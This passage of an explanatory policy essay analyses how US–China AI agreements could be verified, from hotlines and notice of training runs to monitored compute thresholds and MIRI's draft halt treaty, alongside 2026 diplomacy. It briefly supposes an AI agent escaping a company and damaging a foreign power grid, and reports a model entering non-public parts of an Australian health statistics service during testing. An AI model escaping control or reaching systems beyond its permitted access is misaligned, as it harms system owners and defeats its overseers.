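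The difficulty is where to set the trigger. Suppose 500 sites file monthly accounts, and at honest sites the gap between declared and measured work varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. If any gap above 5 per cent triggers an inspection, about 37 inspections a year will be unnecessary. Raising the trigger to 6 per cent reduces that to about eight, but lets larger violations pass. Negotiators would again be deciding how much doubt to accept, but before anyone was under suspicion. A site operator could also accept an occasional unnecessary visit more easily if it was not an accusation.

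An inspection that starts automatically still needs a response if it finds something. Daley suggests combining records that chips produce during training with a rapid procedure for challenges, and agreeing on graduated consequences in advance. These might start with more intensive inspections and later include suspending access to each other's markets.

An agreement needs intermediate penalties because a government may be unwilling to use the largest one. Suppose an agreement is worth 5 to the injured state and a small violation reduces that value by 1. If the state can respond only by ending the agreement, it will lose more by responding than by ignoring the violation, and the violator knows this. The threat of a penalty that takes 0.5 from the injured state and 2 from the violator is more credible. The superpowers had no schedule of intermediate penalties for the illegal Soviet radar at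 Krasnoyarsk, but the radar was a large building that the Soviets could later dismantle, and it gave them no sudden advantage while the two sides argued.

A secret training run could turn a small, temporary lead into a lasting monopoly. Daley avoids this hardest case by assuming that neither side expects it. If one side does expect it, the response has to come before the training run ends, because no penalty agreed in advance is likely to be large enough afterwards.

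## Agreements that need little verification, and those that need a lot

Governments that cannot agree on how to stop secret training runs can still make more limited agreements. The table ranks six possible agreements by how much each side would have to reveal.

| Agreement | What each side reveals | Why a state would keep it | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | That something has gone wrong | Its rival is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack | An unanswered call, or news of an incident from elsewhere |
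| Shared safety research | The methods it chooses to share | Safer systems abroad protect it too | Very little, because a state can withhold work unseen |
| Rules on conduct | Nothing, unless others check | Its own leaders want the same restraint | Leaks or visible harm |
| Notice of large training runs | Sizes, dates and perhaps places | It wants the same warning from its rival | Discovery of a run it did not announce |
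| Monitored threshold | Chip counts, records of use and access to sites | It expects its rival to detect cheating in time and respond | A gap between declared and measured work |
| Halt | Almost all large-scale computing, and some research | It fears superintelligence more than it wants to win | Hidden chips, training runs or research |

The temptation to cheat also grows down the table. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, the new arms were worth 10 to a cheater, each attempt had a one-in-five chance of success, and the other side had to detect an attempt 87 per cent of the time. If cheating gained the violator only 4, a 12 per cent chance of detection would be enough. But a weaker agreement is also worth less to its members, so they lose less if it collapses. If the agreement's value halved as well, the required chance would rise to 49 per cent.

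### Hotlines, shared research and rules on conduct

A hotline is most useful for accidents that the other side would notice anyway. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company and damages a Chinese power grid. If the United States stays silent and China notices, there is a 50 per cent chance that China retaliates, which would do the United States 20 units of harm. A warning reduces the chance of retaliation to 10 per cent but causes 5 units of harm through embarrassment. The expected harm is therefore 7 units with a warning, and 10 units multiplied by the chance that China notices without one. Warning China is the better choice only if that chance is above 70 per cent. The United States would have little reason to report an accident that stayed inside a data centre.

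Crisis lines between the United States and China have a poor record. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate line between the defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and an AI incident could be over by then. China did not use that line during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the balloon incident of 2023.

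A government can refuse to answer a hotline when a call matters most. Koh's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes building the relationship before a crisis, drawing on the agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Regular meetings would also let officials define an incident in advance. But a hotline cannot prove that a message is true, so a government could use it to describe a deliberate attack as an accident.

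When rivals share safety research, each side can judge what it receives but not what the other has kept back. Small, repeated exchanges limit the damage from withholding, because either side can stop when the other's contributions become worthless. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with technical information that reveals no sensitive details, but warns that distrust could hinder progress, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

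Each side can agree to a rule on conduct without revealing secrets if it takes the other's word, but checking compliance can be harder than counting chips. For example, if a rule requires a person to approve every strike, the approval happens inside a command centre, and the strike looks the same from outside with or without it. Inspectors would need the weapon's software and records, and a later update could remove the approval step. Commanders who don't want machines making such decisions have their own reason to obey the rule, but that reason is weaker if they expect to lose a war by waiting for a person's approval.

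### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments' AI commitments in 2026 were all of these kinds, which need little verification. Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious of the talks from the start. Asia Times (2026) reported that they thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI. Officials nevertheless discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called those exchanges candid and constructive.

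Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. A White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. It said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", although the Chinese foreign ministry still referred to an AI dialogue. The ministry's statement confirmed the dialogue and the channel, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two armed forces would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

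Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that outsiders did not know what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not name the channel's staff or describe what should follow an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

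An incident from June 2026 shows how much the definition matters. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company reported no evidence that anyone's records had been accessed. A channel for serious incidents involving either country's models might cover this, but a channel for threats to the other country's security would not, because the system belonged to Australia.

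The American government also limited how far the talks could go. At the September summit, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American description of the agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. China's public summary did not list these topics. A week later, the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue's November session.

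Trump and Xi met on 19 November at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump told the gathering that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation when the two met, but it did not describe a specific safety mechanism.

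The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to AsiaOne's report of the interview, he said at one point that people must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that no major military operation may begin without human involvement. If an officer approved an air campaign and software then chose every target, the campaign would satisfy the second version but not the first. Bessent added that competition would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

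| Commitment | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Hold a regular dialogue | Anyone, if the governments announce the meetings |
| Keep an incident channel open | Either government, by testing the line |
| Warn promptly of serious incidents | The other government, if it learns of the incident some other way |
| Exchange methods for testing models | Each government, but only for the material it receives |
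| Keep humans involved in military decisions | Nobody outside the armed forces concerned |

None of these commitments limits what either country may build. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new commitment there is more likely to come from the two leaders than from the wider group.

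### From notice to monitored thresholds

A notice agreement would go further by requiring each government to tell the other before a large training run began, but neither would have to cancel anything. Daley considers this weaker than a cap on capability but still useful, because it makes surprise less damaging while both sides continue to develop AI.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. The agreement needed no inspectors because early-warning satellites would have detected an unannounced launch within minutes. No comparable system reveals when an AI training run starts in a data centre that is already busy.

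A government might still give honest notice if being caught in a lie would do it serious harm. Suppose a state gains 3 by hiding a run but loses 10 if the run is discovered, because discovery would cause an emergency race. Hiding the run is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 30 per cent. Intelligence agencies, leaks and satellite images might make discovery that likely. That chance would not deter a state if the run could produce a lasting monopoly, because the gain would be far larger than 3.

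Advance notice also creates a security risk, because foreign spies who learn the date and place of a training run will know when and where to look for new model weights to steal. Governments could reduce this risk by giving the month instead of the day, or by naming the company but not the site.

The reference case adds monitoring to the notice rules. In Daley's version, national law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive only specified reports, compare them with lists of chips, and ask for restricted access to a site if the figures did not match. Other countries that host chips or rent out computing would have to cooperate too. The two governments could adopt the notice rules first and add the checks later, but until then the notices would be least reliable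 for the runs that most worried the other side.

### A draft treaty for a halt

The most demanding proposal comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI until researchers knew how to proceed safely. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe.

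| Subject | Main rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if declared and monitored |
| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Research that brings superintelligence closer or undermines verification | Banned |

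The ceiling is a hundredth of the threshold used in most earlier examples, and about a twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop a developer from taking a strong existing model and continuing to improve it.

Members would move their chips into a limited number of declared facilities, where inspectors would count them and monitor their use. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Members would share intelligence about suspicious sites with an international technical body, which could demand inspections.

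States outside the treaty would find it hard to obtain chips, which would give them a reason to join. The draft also allows members to act against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These measures start with trade restrictions and sanctions but can extend to sabotage and military force.

Scher and colleagues conceded that governments did not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They thought its terms would be technically sufficient if states adopted them in 2025, but warned that new capabilities or training methods could weaken the treaty.

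The research ban is meant to slow the improvements in training methods that would make the ceiling ineffective. If the compute needed to train a given model halves every eight months, the rate used earlier, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP at signing would fit under the ceiling after about four and a half years. If the ban lengthened the halving time to two years, it would take about 13 years. But research is harder to monitor than chips, because a better training method may begin as one person's idea and can be tested on a few machines. Enforcing the ban would mean watching people, including many university researchers with no wish to build anything dangerous.

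Another gap is that a developer could carry out a run it must declare on a cluster too small to require registration. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²² FLOP, enough to require a declaration, in about 18 days, though they are far too few to reach the ceiling quickly. One such run would not produce a frontier model, but it could help the developer test forbidden improvements.

A halt also gives a cheater the largest reward, because everyone else has stopped. To give up that reward, a government has to believe either that superintelligence would probably destroy it too or that other governments would catch its cheating in time. Chinese leaders might also object that the treaty would preserve the American lead, since each country could keep using the models it already had.

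The provisions on non-members may be the most dangerous part. Sanctions might work on a small state that depends on imported chips. Threatening a nuclear power with sabotage or air strikes would raise the same problems as MAIM, including unclear evidence, an uncertain red line and the risk of retaliation. A state that never signed would also deny that the members had any right to attack it. Supporters can answer that a halt would protect nobody if one country could continue. That is right if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI thinks, but governments that doubt the danger will mainly see a threat of war.

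### Agreement after a crisis

Demanding agreements look out of reach in present politics. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), argues that better summits and clearer principles cannot overcome the basic conflict of interest, and that a disaster may have to happen before governments cooperate. Washington and Beijing put national advantage first, other countries want access to the technology, and governments know much less about frontier models than the companies that build them. A financial collapse, an autonomous weapon that started a conflict or a loss of control over an AI system could leave governments worse off doing nothing than cooperating.

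Their history supports part of this argument. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, states used the existing IAEA to quickly negotiate binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, governments coordinated through the G20, turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and adopted the Basel III rules on bank capital. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the speed of the financial response to four conditions: the major economies suffered at the same time, officials understood how the damage spread, the main institutions were already in place, and a few authorities had emergency powers.

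An AI disaster might not meet those conditions. If an American model damaged Chinese hospitals, the two governments would not suffer alike, and they might spend weeks disputing whether it was an accident. Even developers cannot always explain why a model acted as it did. Poorer countries had little say in the financial reforms, and many governments could have just as little if a few AI powers wrote the rules in an emergency.

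The WannaCry attack of May 2017 had much smaller international effects. The malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, locking files and demanding payment, and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but Wilkinson and colleagues find that little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority or a prepared procedure. They credit the attack with clarifying that states should not target services such as health care. However, the UN norms they cite date from 2015, so WannaCry at most strengthened an existing norm.

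COVID-19 is an even larger counterexample, since it killed many millions of people without producing a coordinated response. The paper acknowledges that a crisis does not guarantee coordination and that the opportunity soon passes. Its evidence is also weakest for the agreements that need the most verification. The two conventions adopted in 1986 after Chernobyl required states to report accidents that could affect other countries and arranged for emergency help. They did not restrict anyone's reactors or weapons, and a state could comply while revealing much less than a monitored threshold would require.

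The dialogue and incident channel, agreed six months after the paper appeared, show that rivals can begin talking without a disaster on that scale. They are consistent with the paper's main claim, because Wilkinson and colleagues allowed for limited cooperation in narrow areas.

### Joint tests before an agreement

The nuclear test ban offers a different model. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from both sides of the Cold War studied how stations around the world could detect underground nuclear explosions. The group's job did not include negotiating a ban. It organised large international trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995, in which countries exchanged recordings and analysed them at shared centres.

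When governments began negotiating the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1994, they could already draw on tested methods and on seismologists who had worked together for years. They finished the text in 1996. The seismologists had kept meeting through the tense early 1980s, which is good evidence that technical work can continue when political agreement is impossible. It is weaker evidence that such work causes agreement, because formal negotiations began only after the Cold War had ended and the treaty has still not entered into force.

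An AI group would face harder conditions. Seismologists already exchanged earthquake records for ordinary science, whereas companies keep records of chip use secret. The original group also took 20 years. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, it would fall about a billionfold in that time. Daley recommends faster rounds of tests, in which laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and government agencies would measure what a method detects, what information it reveals and how quickly it raises an alarm.

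The two accounts agree about preparation but differ on whether political leaders will accept real limits before a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft modular treaties in advance, agree on unacceptable risks, fund technical institutes with a role in emergencies and set up private diplomatic channels. Testing verification methods would be worthwhile in either case, because a government seeking an agreement after a crisis would need methods that worked, and the secure hardware described earlier could take years to develop.

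American and Chinese engineers could start by building a small cluster from older chips, running agreed training jobs on it and comparing what each side's instruments detected and revealed. This would not require admitting anyone to a working data centre. The dialogue created in September could sponsor the work, since Kratsios objected to global governance and a joint experiment would give neither government authority over the other. But the agenda Bessent described covers tests of AI models, not tests of ways to verify an agreement.
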